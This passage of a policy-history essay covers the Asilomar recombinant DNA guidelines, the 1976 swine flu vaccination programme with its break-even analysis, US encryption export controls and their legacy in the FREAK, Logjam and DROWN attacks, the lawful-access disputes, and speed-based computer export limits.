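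The committee also called for an international meeting, held in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. About 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records their agreement that most of the work could resume if each experiment had containment to match its estimated risk, but that a few experiments, such as cloning genes from highly dangerous pathogens, should wait. Precautions were to be strictest at the beginning and to change as knowledge of the risks improved.

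### The containment levels of 1976

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines that combined two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working practices, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks, of the kind used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment relied on bacteria that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. EK1 used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that scientists had kept since the 1920s and that colonised the gut poorly. EK2 used a version of K-12 so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million should survive an escape. EK3 required tests in animals and people to confirm that weakness.

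The guidelines were stricter for DNA from sources more closely related to humans. Cloning random fragments of primate DNA required either P4 with an EK2 host or P3 with an EK3 host, while DNA from most cold-blooded animals needed only P2 with EK2. The guidelines also banned six kinds of experiment, including any release of modified organisms into the environment. They bound only institutions that took NIH money, though companies mostly said they would comply.

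### How the rules loosened

Some of the evidence came from people who swallowed K-12 in experiments and cleared it within days. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen, because the strain lacks many of the traits a successful pathogen needs. That year, biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain long interruptions, which bacteria cannot remove. An animal gene picked at random would therefore seldom produce a working protein in *E. coli*.

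NIH scientists tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. Under maximum (P4) containment, they inserted DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into the K-12 strain of E. coli. The results, published in 1979, showed that mice did not become infected when they ate or were injected with bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA.

By then many laboratories had also worked with recombinant DNA for years without any known illness. That record is weaker evidence than the experiments because, as with Y2K, the precautions might explain the lack of harm.

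NIH relaxed the guidelines several times. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted some experiments and lowered the required containment levels for many others. A year later, most work with K-12 needed only P1. In 1982 NIH dropped the remaining outright bans but kept special review for the most worrying experiments, such as cloning genes for potent toxins. Its advisory committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines entirely voluntary.

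These changes were fairly easy because the NIH director could make them on the committee's advice. Congress had considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. If it had written the 1976 containment levels into law, each relaxation might have needed another vote.

### What the caution cost and what it left out

The research delays are known mainly from individual cases. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to use a P4 laboratory. Its samples were contaminated, and it cloned the rat gene instead. The company Genentech avoided the P4 requirement by building the human gene chemically, and insulin made with its method won US approval in 1982. Tumour virus research was set back more, since cloning the viruses' DNA required very high containment or was forbidden until the 1979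 revision. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter and came to regard it as a mistake. Still, most of the known delays lasted months or a few years, and they did not stop the biotechnology industry from forming.

The Asilomar organisers had limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Critics objected that scientists had reduced a public question to a technical one that they could answer themselves. The omission of weapons looks worse in retrospect, because the Soviet Union was then secretly setting up Biopreparat, a biological weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering. Containment rules could not have stopped that programme, and a broader agenda might not have either. But the later evidence that accidents were less likely than people had feared did not show that deliberate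 misuse was also less likely.

### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976 influenza spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died after an overnight hike. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and several others had swine flu, a relative of the virus that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study for the next administration's health secretary, put the known outbreak at one death, thirteen sick men and up to 500 infected recruits. By March, investigators had found no other human-to-human spread anywhere in the world.

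Few people under 50 would have had antibodies to the virus. *Lessons Learned from 1976 Swine Influenza Program*, a later draft by the US health department, says scientists thought a new strain inevitably led to a pandemic. They had little evidence besides the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968.

CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Neustadt and Fineberg found that most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent but did not discuss these figures with one another. Three days later CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability on 15 March, an official told him it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean greater than zero, which he considered enough to act on. The same day, with no new evidence since the advisers' meeting, he wrote to the budget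 director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976".

Sencer's memo reached President Gerald Ford in a briefing from the budget director, Lynn (1976), in *Swine Influenza Program Meeting*. It gave four options:

| Option | What the federal government would do | Federal cost |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Leave vaccination to manufacturers, states and individuals | No new spending |
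| Minimum response | Buy vaccine for 58 million federal beneficiaries and encourage everyone else to get it | Up to $40 million |
| Government programme | Buy vaccine for everyone and deliver it through state health departments | $190 million |
| Combined approach | Buy vaccine for everyone and deliver it through public clinics and private doctors | $134 million |

The memo recommended the combined approach and described the choice as "go or no go", because manufacturers had to start production within weeks. On 24 March Ford announced a $135 million programme to vaccinate every American. In *Remarks Announcing the National Swine Flu Immunization Program*, Ford (1976) reminded listeners that 548,000 people had died in the United States in the 1918 pandemic. Congress approved the money within three weeks.

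### The vaccination programme and its halt

Trials in the spring showed that a single dose worked poorly in children, so the programme began with adults only. Then insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, and the manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine until August, when Congress made the federal government liable for claims. Vaccinations began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people died after receiving shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Several states suspended vaccination, although investigators found no link between the deaths and the vaccine.

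By mid-December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, twice as many as in any earlier flu season but less than a fifth of the population. In November, doctors in Minnesota had reported a case of Guillain–Barré syndrome in a vaccinated person. The syndrome causes paralysis by making the immune system attack the nerves. Most patients recover, but some die. A month later CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in people vaccinated in the month before they fell ill. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. In January CDC's advisers estimated one extra case for every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinations, which comes to 200 to 400 cases among 40 million people.

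The pandemic never came, and Hansen and Tickner count the programme among their four confirmed false positives. Its full cost is uncertain. CDC budgeted $100 million for vaccine, $26 million for grants to states and $9 million for administration and other expenses, according to *Answers to Questions Regarding Swine Flu Program* (1977) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Reported spending was about $103 million, but another GAO review, *The Swine Flu Program*, warned that the total could far exceed the $135 million appropriated. The programme also diverted money from school immunisation and venereal disease control, and *Questions on the Swine Flu Program* (1977) concluded that nobody could measure the resulting harm. Many costs were still unsettled when GAO published *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* in 1979.

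### Make the vaccine, store it and wait

The four options did not include stockpiling, which meant manufacturing the vaccine but beginning injections only if swine flu reappeared. Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, raised the idea at the March meeting. He thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies, and he asked what evidence would make the government switch from vaccinating to stockpiling. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered. Alexander was not among the experts Ford consulted two weeks later.

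CDC objected that flu would spread faster than people could be immunized. The agency expected a pandemic strain to become widespread in less than two months, while vaccinating the country would take two to three months and each person would need another two weeks to become immune. Officials also feared the political consequences if people died while vaccine sat in refrigerators.

In June, Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and stood beside Ford at the announcement, changed his mind and argued for stockpiling the swine flu vaccine. He wanted trained volunteers in every neighbourhood, ready to vaccinate an area within a day or two. Neustadt and Fineberg fault CDC's study of stockpiling for assuming that emergency clinics would close one day a week and that workers would have to be recruited and trained after the alarm. But state officials said their plans had gone too far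 to change, and a clear majority of the advisers voted to continue.

The autumn campaign gave some support to each side. Vaccinating 40 million people in ten or eleven weeks was far too slow to stop a pandemic already under way, but most of those weeks passed without any visible threat. When Missouri reported a single human case in November, demand for the vaccine rose as far away as New York City, so people would probably have sought vaccination much faster in a real emergency.

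### Working out the break-even probability

In his memo, Sencer put the cost of the 1968–69 pandemic at $3.2 billion. If vaccination would have prevented all of a loss that size, a $134 million programme was worth its cost as long as the probability of a pandemic was above 4.2 percent.

CDC specialists expected to reach at most 150 million of the country's 213 million people. If the vaccine protected 70 percent of them, a figure chosen here for illustration, the programme would have averted only about half the loss. Vaccinating that many people would also have caused 750 to 1,500 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, at the rate estimated in January 1977. The last row below values each case at $100,000, which is roughly the $3.2 billion divided by the number of deaths in 1968–69. This value is deliberately high, since most patients recover.

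| Assumption | Cost | Loss averted in a pandemic | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine averts the whole loss | $134 million | $3.2 billion | 4.2 percent |
| Vaccine averts half the loss | $134 million | $1.6 billion | 8.4 percent |
| Half the loss, with injuries counted | $209–284 million | $1.6 billion | 13–18 percent |

Other adjustments lower the thresholds. If the $3.2 billion was in 1968–69 prices, adjusting for inflation to 1976 would cut the thresholds by more than a third. The memo also gave 450,000 American deaths for 1918, about 14 times the toll of 1968–69. If a new pandemic had even a one in ten chance of being 14 times as costly as the 1968–69 one, the average loss would more than double and the last row would fall to between 6 and 8 percent.

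The programme fails every row of the table at a probability of 2 percent, the lowest of the advisers' private estimates, and passes every row at 20 percent. The case for vaccinating everyone therefore depended on a probability that the advisers never debated.

Stockpiling the vaccine would have changed the calculation, because most of the money went on vaccine that both plans required. At a 5 percent chance of a pandemic, the expected loss from having no usable vaccine in time was $80 million, about the same as the lower estimate for injuries from vaccinating everyone at once. Waiting was therefore about as good as immediate vaccination, even if the stored vaccine would have come too late to help anyone. At a 20 percent chance, waiting made sense only if emergency vaccination could still deliver about 60 to 80 percent of the benefit. These comparisons use an injury rate that nobody knew in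 March, though one CDC epidemiologist already expected some neurological complications.

### Wrong when made, or only in hindsight?

Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defend the decision they helped carry out. They argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, and that the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome if swine flu had spread. Both points support having vaccine ready. Ordering it in March was sound because manufacturers could not wait and the advisers put the odds of a pandemic high enough to justify insuring against one.

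The decision to inject everyone was a mistake even given what officials knew at the time. The production deadline did not apply to that decision, and waiting until September would have let them see whether swine flu appeared during the southern hemisphere's winter. It had not appeared there by late June, and the trials had already ruled out vaccinating most children that summer. Fear of rapid spread was a serious argument for vaccinating before the flu season, but not for deciding to do so six months in advance. Sencer and Millar acknowledge that Ford's personal announcement made the decision even harder to reverse.

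The programme had an excellent system for detecting harm from the vaccine, which is why it stopped within weeks of the first reports. It had no similar system for detecting that the threat of swine flu was fading. GAO later recommended that when officials must act on very limited scientific data, they should decide in advance at what points to re-evaluate the programme. Neustadt and Fineberg take up this advice in their closing chapter, *Reflections*. They also propose that every group of experts say in advance what new information would change its recommendations.

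## Export controls on encryption and their after-effects, 1991 to 2016

The US government was quick to halt the swine flu vaccinations, but it took most of the 1990s to give up its limits on the export of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with a secret key can read it. Remnants of those limits stayed in web software for another 15 years and exposed ordinary users to attack. Officials had feared that foreign governments, criminals and terrorists would use strong encryption to evade American eavesdropping. This did happen to some extent, whereas the feared swine flu pandemic never came, so encryption is a less obvious false alarm.

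### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, controlled most advanced cryptography in the United States. Cryptography was used mainly for military, diplomatic and intelligence work (National Research Council, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996). Export law therefore listed encryption as a munition, and each sale abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which took the NSA's advice. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) points out that the law did not require officials to consider whether refusing a licence would work, so they could block a sale even if the customer could buy an equivalent product elsewhere.

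The NSA wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption among its foreign targets, though senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some access to those targets' communications. The FBI was worried about domestic wiretaps. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 report in which the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would "establish an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". The FBI wanted to ban any encryption that police could not read in real time.

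In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread around the world. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not object. Unlike a fast computer or an AI chip, a program costs nothing to copy and can leave the country over a telephone line.

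### What a 40-bit key was worth

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with the company RSA Data Security on an easier export process for mass-market software. Products could be exported with little review if they used one of two approved encryption methods with a key of at most 40 bits. The numbers used to exchange keys could have at most 512 bits. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and concluded that it was probably a political compromise.

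A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys. Forty bits give about 1.1 trillion, and each further bit doubles the number. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try the keys one by one and will find the right one, on average, after trying half of them.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate did the same with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977, had 65,536 times as many possible keys. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a DES message in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost under $250,000. The machine tested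 around 90 billion keys a second and, by luck, found the right one after about a quarter of the search.

| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at the 1996 computer's speed | Full search at the 1998 machine's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,700 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ years | 10²⁰ years |

Forty-bit encryption gave a company's trade secrets little protection against a determined thief, but it could still hamper an intelligence agency. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment had a fraction of a second to filter out a message not worth recording. Even weak encryption, if widely used, would have interfered with this filtering and filled the agency's disks with unread messages.

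### The Clipper chip and key escrow

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed giving Americans strong encryption that police could still decrypt. Manufacturers would build a government-designed chip called Clipper into telephones. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split in half, storing the halves with two federal agencies in an arrangement known as key escrow. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit key. The chip encrypted this key with its permanent one and sent the encrypted copy along with the conversation. An investigator with a court order could then collect the two halves, recover the key for the call and listen.

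In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to bypass the key escrow system in the Clipper chip. A receiving chip checked the escrow data only with a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a computer could use trial and error to produce fake data that passed. Callers would then have strong encryption without a usable spare key for the police. The chip also attracted few customers.

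The administration tried again in 1996 with "key recovery", in which private companies would hold the spare keys. In October Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building key recovery into later ones. They had to show progress every six months to keep their licences. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop such products, but in 1997 a group of leading cryptographers warned that key recovery on this scale would sacrifice security and was far beyond what anyone knew how to build. The European Commission rejected the idea the same year.

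### How the government gave way

In February 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the State Department for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and later found that the export licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it. In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department, which regulates goods with both civilian and military uses. Patel struck down the new rules as well, and an appeals court agreed with her in 1999. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the question never reached the Supreme Court.

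Another judge had already dismissed a similar suit by the engineer Phil Karn. The State Department had told Karn he needed a licence to export a diskette of source code from *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that had sold more than 1,500 copies overseas.

Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the dispute and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign markets decided the outcome. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, recalled that the court cases were never treated as important in policy papers for the president, but Richard George, a former NSA technical director, considered those cases the main reason the policy collapsed. The interviews cannot settle the matter, because most of the people Jarvis and Martin approached did not take part and the rest were recalling events from 25 years earlier. Diffie and Landau put more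 weight on the internet and on freely shared source code, which no single company controlled.

In September 1998, two months after the 56-hour search, the administration relaxed its rules on exporting 56-bit encryption. By then customers expected 128-bit keys. A year later, as a bill to end most of the controls was heading to the House floor, Gore announced that the administration would make much the same change itself. From 14 January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of almost any length after a single government review, though controls on sales to foreign governments remained.

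### Estimates of the cost

The National Research Council examined the economic damage from the controls in 1996 but could not put a figure on it. The affected market might be worth several hundred million dollars a year counting only specialised security products, or tens of billions counting everything that could contain encryption. A "lost sale" was also hard to define, because a foreign customer might avoid American suppliers over licensing delays or high prices and seldom explained which.

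The Business Software Alliance said in 1993 that export controls put $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue at risk, but a survey of known losses in the same year, cited by another trade association, found $160 million.

The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, published the best-known cost estimate in April 1998. *bytes* (Oldfield, 1998) gives its range as $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. In *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998), the study's main author, Erik Olbeter, called it the first systematic calculation from outside the high-tech industry. None of these news items identifies who paid for the study.

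Metzger (1998) relayed in *Edupage, 21 May 1998* that only $9 billion of the total was lost sales of encryption software. According to *Current Risks*, a Stanford student project, the rest included network equipment, online trade that customers would not trust and "spillover" effects. Even the $9 billion looks high, because it averages $1.8 billion a year, and Ellison's email *Re: CBO estimates* (1997) quotes a figure of $500 million to $1 billion for all US encryption sales in 1996. Although the market was growing fast, the controls would have had to block annual sales worth about two to four times those 1996 sales.

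Most of the predicted loss also fell in years when the controls no longer applied. FreedomWorks' *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy* gives the institute's 1999 estimate as $2.8 billion to $9.8 billion. If the 1998 figure was no higher, around four fifths of the total fell between 2000 and 2002, after the government had given way. Lost sales are also not the same as economic harm, because workers and capital can move to other uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* put the real loss from all US export controls in recent years, not just those on encryption, at $500 million to $14 billion.

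McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, reported that key escrow would raise the institute's total cost estimate to $140 billion. The extra $44 billion comes to almost $9 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated $200 million to $2 billion.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that included Microsoft and Intel, partly funded the survey. Hoffman and colleagues found the products through web searches, trade publications and appeals to mailing lists, and did not measure sales. In 1996 the National Research Council looked at brochures from a predecessor of the survey and found several products with serious flaws, including one that accepted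 a single-character password, but it did not think American security products were any better on average.

The German company Brokat was the standard example of a foreign company that benefited from the controls. It entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it had half the European market. But it became insolvent in 2001, and American companies continued to dominate the world software market. Some firms lost business because of the controls, but the lasting damage that industry had predicted did not occur.

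The controls also weakened security for Americans, although the law did not limit encryption inside the United States. Netscape sold a domestic version of its browser with 128-bit encryption, but most users downloaded the free version, which had 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too. Other companies avoided the cost of two versions by selling only the weak one. The FBI told the National Research Council that the controls might have slowed the spread of encryption in the United States.

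Whether the controls were worth their cost depends heavily on which estimate is right, as a rough break-even calculation shows. Suppose that US intelligence was worth the $26.6 billion the government spent on it in 1997. If the controls cost $300 million a year, they paid for themselves by preserving about 1 percent of that value. If they cost $7 billion a year, the annual average of the Economic Strategy Institute's lower figure, they had to preserve more than a quarter. A policy that slowed encryption worldwide could plausibly have preserved 1 percent, but not a quarter. Neither cost estimate includes the harm that weak encryption did to people who never bought a security product, and some of that harm appeared only later.

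### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

Browsers and web servers protect their connections with a protocol called TLS, whose earlier versions were called SSL. In the 1990s its designers included weaker "export-grade" encryption modes so that American companies could legally export software that used it. After 2000 nobody needed these modes, but many programs still supported them. Researchers showed in 2015 and 2016 that an attacker could use them against people whose own software was modern.

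The FREAK attack, announced in March 2015, exploited the 512-bit limit on numbers used to exchange keys. In the RSA method, a server publishes a number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor that number can read what browsers encrypt with it. In 1999 researchers needed months and about 300 computers to factor a 512-bit number, but by 2015 it took hours and about $100 of rented computing.

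The attacker had to control part of the connection, for example a café's wireless network. When a browser requested normal encryption from a server, the attacker changed the request to one for export-grade RSA. The server replied with a 512-bit key, signed with its strong key. The browser should have rejected a key it had not requested, but bugs in software from Apple, Google, Microsoft and others made it accept the key. The browser then used the weak key to encrypt the secret from which both sides derived their encryption keys. After factoring the 512-bit number, the attacker could read the secret and then read or alter the whole connection. Many servers reused the same export key for days or weeks, so the attacker could factor it in advance.

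Logjam, published two months later, worked without such a bug. It attacked Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which both sides use a public prime *p* and a public number *g*. The server picks a secret *b* and sends *g*ᵇ mod *p*, the remainder when *g*ᵇ is divided by *p*. The browser picks a secret *a* and sends *g*ᵃ mod *p*. Each side can calculate *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p*, while an eavesdropper first has to work out *a* or *b*.

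The attacker again changed the browser's request to an export-grade one, and the server replied with a 512-bit prime. The server's signature covered the prime but not the name of the chosen method, so the attacker could relabel the reply as normal encryption, and the browser accepted it as an ordinary exchange with a small prime. Most of the computation needed to find the secret depends only on the prime, so it can be done in advance. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues spent a week preparing for one common prime and could then break each connection that used it in about a minute. Among popular sites, 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same prime.

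The DROWN attack, announced in March 2016, could decrypt connections that used up-to-date TLS and a strong RSA key. The attacker recorded connections and sent altered copies of their encrypted secrets to any server that had the same key and still supported SSL 2, a 1995 predecessor of TLS. The server replied with data encrypted under an export-grade key with only 40 secret bits. By trying all 1.1 trillion possible keys, the attacker learned whether the altered copy had decrypted into a correctly formatted message, and each success revealed more about the original secret. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues needed about 1,000 recorded connections and 40,000 probes of the server to decrypt one connection (*DROWN*, 2016). The computing took under eight hours and cost $440.

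The researchers scanned the internet to find out how many websites were exposed:

| Attack | Popular sites exposed (top million domains) | Sites with browser-trusted certificates exposed |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 9.6 percent | 36.7 percent |
| Logjam | 8.4 percent | 3.4 percent |
| DROWN | 25 percent | 22 percent |

DROWN threatened 33 percent of all web servers that offered encrypted connections. About half of those did not support SSL 2 themselves but shared a key with another server that did, often an email server.

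No theft through any of the three attacks is publicly known, so the known harm is mainly the work of repairing software in a hurry. Software makers and server operators share the blame with export policy, because they had 15 years to remove the old modes. DROWN also depended on a flaw in the handling of RSA messages that a cryptographer had described in 1998. Still, nobody would have built 40-bit modes into a security protocol in the mid-1990s without the export rules, and no estimate from that decade included the cost of leaving them there.

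### Did encryption defeat investigators?

In 1997 Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had defended Clipper, and William Baugh, a former FBI official, collected criminal cases that involved encryption. They estimated that there were at least 500 such cases worldwide and that the number was growing by 50 to 100 percent a year. In most of the investigations they heard about, encryption had not stopped the police, who guessed passwords, found keys or used other evidence.

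US courts have collected figures on encryption in criminal wiretaps since 2001. The report for 2012 was the first to include cases, four in all, in which encryption kept officials from reading the messages. In 2014 judges authorised 3,554 wiretaps. Officials encountered encryption in 25 of them and could not decrypt the messages in four. For more than a decade after the liberalisation, the records show little sign of the sanctuary for criminals that the FBI had warned of. These figures omit cases in which investigators did not apply for a wiretap because they expected to find only encrypted messages. By 2019 officials were reporting encryption in several hundred wiretaps a year and could not decrypt the messages in most of them.

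How much access to communications the NSA lost to encryption is secret. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001. When Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls a few weeks later, neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported the idea. The agency also found ways around encryption. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme costing about $250 million a year to influence the design of commercial products and make them easier to exploit. So the NSA had lost enough access for the programme to seem worth the expense, but far from all of it.

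Critics who called the controls futile because strong encryption was available abroad were only partly right in 1996. The National Research Council noted that the main foreign powers used their own ciphers, which export rules could not affect. But few foreign companies sold word processors, browsers or other everyday software with encryption built in, and most people use whatever comes with the product. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency expected criminals and terrorists to write their own encryption and make mistakes it could exploit, and that it cared much more about the products of large companies. The controls did slow the adoption of encryption in those products. The National Research Council recommended relaxing them gradually, without abolishing them, to "buy time" for the agencies to adapt.

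The FBI overestimated how soon encryption would hinder ordinary investigations, but the government's larger mistake was limiting the strength of exported encryption. As more people used the internet for shopping, banking and business, weak encryption exposed them to theft and espionage, which the FBI and NSA were also supposed to prevent. The 40-bit limit was indefensible by 1995, when a researcher with borrowed computers could break 40-bit encryption in about a week. Officials had a reasonable case for slowing the spread of encryption in the 1980s, when it had few civilian uses, but a poor one a decade later. They were slow to correct even acknowledged mistakes. The administration promised in 1994 to let travellers take encrypted laptops abroad without a licence, but took two years to issue the rule.

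### The dispute over lawful access since 2014

The FBI's earlier warning became more realistic when companies began to encrypt data by default. From 2014 Apple no longer held the keys to data on newer iPhones, and in 2016 WhatsApp finished extending end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, to its billion users. When data is encrypted in these ways, a court order to the company produces little of the content.

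In February 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock the phone of a gunman who had helped kill 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused. The FBI dropped the case the next month after paying an outside firm to open the phone. It later told Congress and the public that encryption had locked it out of nearly 7,800 devices in a single year. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many devices more than once, and the Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

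Even the corrected number means many investigations, and child abuse cases give police a stronger argument than the wiretap figures do. Technology companies find most known abuse images by scanning what users send, which they cannot do in the same way on end-to-end encrypted services. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received reports of about seven million fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023, and linked the drop partly to Meta's introduction of such encryption. Many people may share the same image, so the drop does not show how many fewer children were abused, but it is evidence that police have lost leads. *Backdoors and Balance Sheets* (Mortimer and Gladwin, 2024) reports that the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand has repeatedly called for stricter regulation and more help from companies.

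Police have also succeeded without a general back door. In 2020, French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and by 2023 Europol had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests. The danger of building in access became clearer in 2024, when hackers linked to the Chinese government penetrated American telephone companies and reportedly reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. US cybersecurity officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

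Britain nevertheless went further than any American proposal since Clipper. *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026) recounts how it secretly ordered Apple in January 2025 to provide a way into encrypted iCloud data belonging to users anywhere in the world. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature under which Apple holds no keys to most of a user's stored data. Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain rather than build a back door. Those users now have weaker protection because of a measure meant to help their own government catch criminals and spies, as Americans with 40-bit browsers did in the 1990s.

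After American objections, the British government narrowed its demand to UK users. Apple challenged the narrower order too, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). *UK Government Forced To Disclose Secret Apple Backdoor Order* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that on 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, told the government to confirm that it had issued a secret order to Apple. The ruling did not address whether Britain may require Apple to hold a key.

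## Export limits set by computer speed, 1979 to 2006

American officials limited exports of computers by speed, much as they limited exports of encryption by key length. The Export Administration Act of 1979 allowed the Commerce Department to require licences for civilian goods with military uses, and the department came to require them for computers that exceeded a set number of operations per second. This rule should have been easier to enforce than the one on encryption, because a computer is harder to smuggle than a program. But ordinary computers kept getting faster, and by 1999 a desktop Macintosh exceeded a limit that the government had set for high-performance machines less than four years earlier.

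### The military uses of fast computers

Governments used fast computers to design nuclear weapons and aircraft, break codes, and process signals from radar and submarine sensors. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) points out that computing power alone is not enough to design nuclear weapons, the most feared of these uses. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules, and simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests, which few countries have. Fast computers most help countries that already have such data, because they can then develop new warheads with fewer tests, which also makes the work easier to hide.

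Weapons laboratories did want American computers. After the United States refused several sales for nuclear work, Russia reportedly evaded the controls to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Moving them to a civilian computing centre took two years of negotiation. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute, which returned it that November.

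The world had only a few supercomputers in the 1980s, and American firms made almost all of them. The United States and Japan, the other main producer, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales. CoCom, a committee of Western allies, had restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc since 1949.

### MTOPS and the country tiers

In 1991 the Commerce Department began to rate computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. "Theoretical" meant that the rating came from the design of the hardware, not from a test. The formula also adjusted for word length, the number of bits a processor handles as one number, because longer words allow more precise calculation. It multiplied the rate of operations by

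1/3 + *w*/96

where *w* is the word length in bits. An operation on 64-bit numbers therefore counted in full and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two thirds. MTOPS measured how fast a machine could work, whereas the FLOP thresholds in recent AI rules count the total computation used to train a model.

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Exports to Tier 2, which included South Korea and most of Latin America, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 covered 50 countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia. Exports there needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer had links to the military or to weapons programmes, and above 7,000 otherwise. Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, was under a virtual embargo.

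The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) gave two reasons for these numbers. The Bureau expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and it had found many strategic uses for machines of 10,000 MTOPS and above. Only the second reason concerned danger. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) reported that "no definitive line" separated militarily useful computers from the rest, and availability alone drove the later increases.

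| Announced | Licence limit in MTOPS (tier 3 from 1996) | Ordinary hardware at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Intel 386 chip: about 6 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Machines of 7,000 expected to be common by 1998 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military (from January 2000), 12,300 civilian | New desktop chips: 1,700 to 2,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | – |
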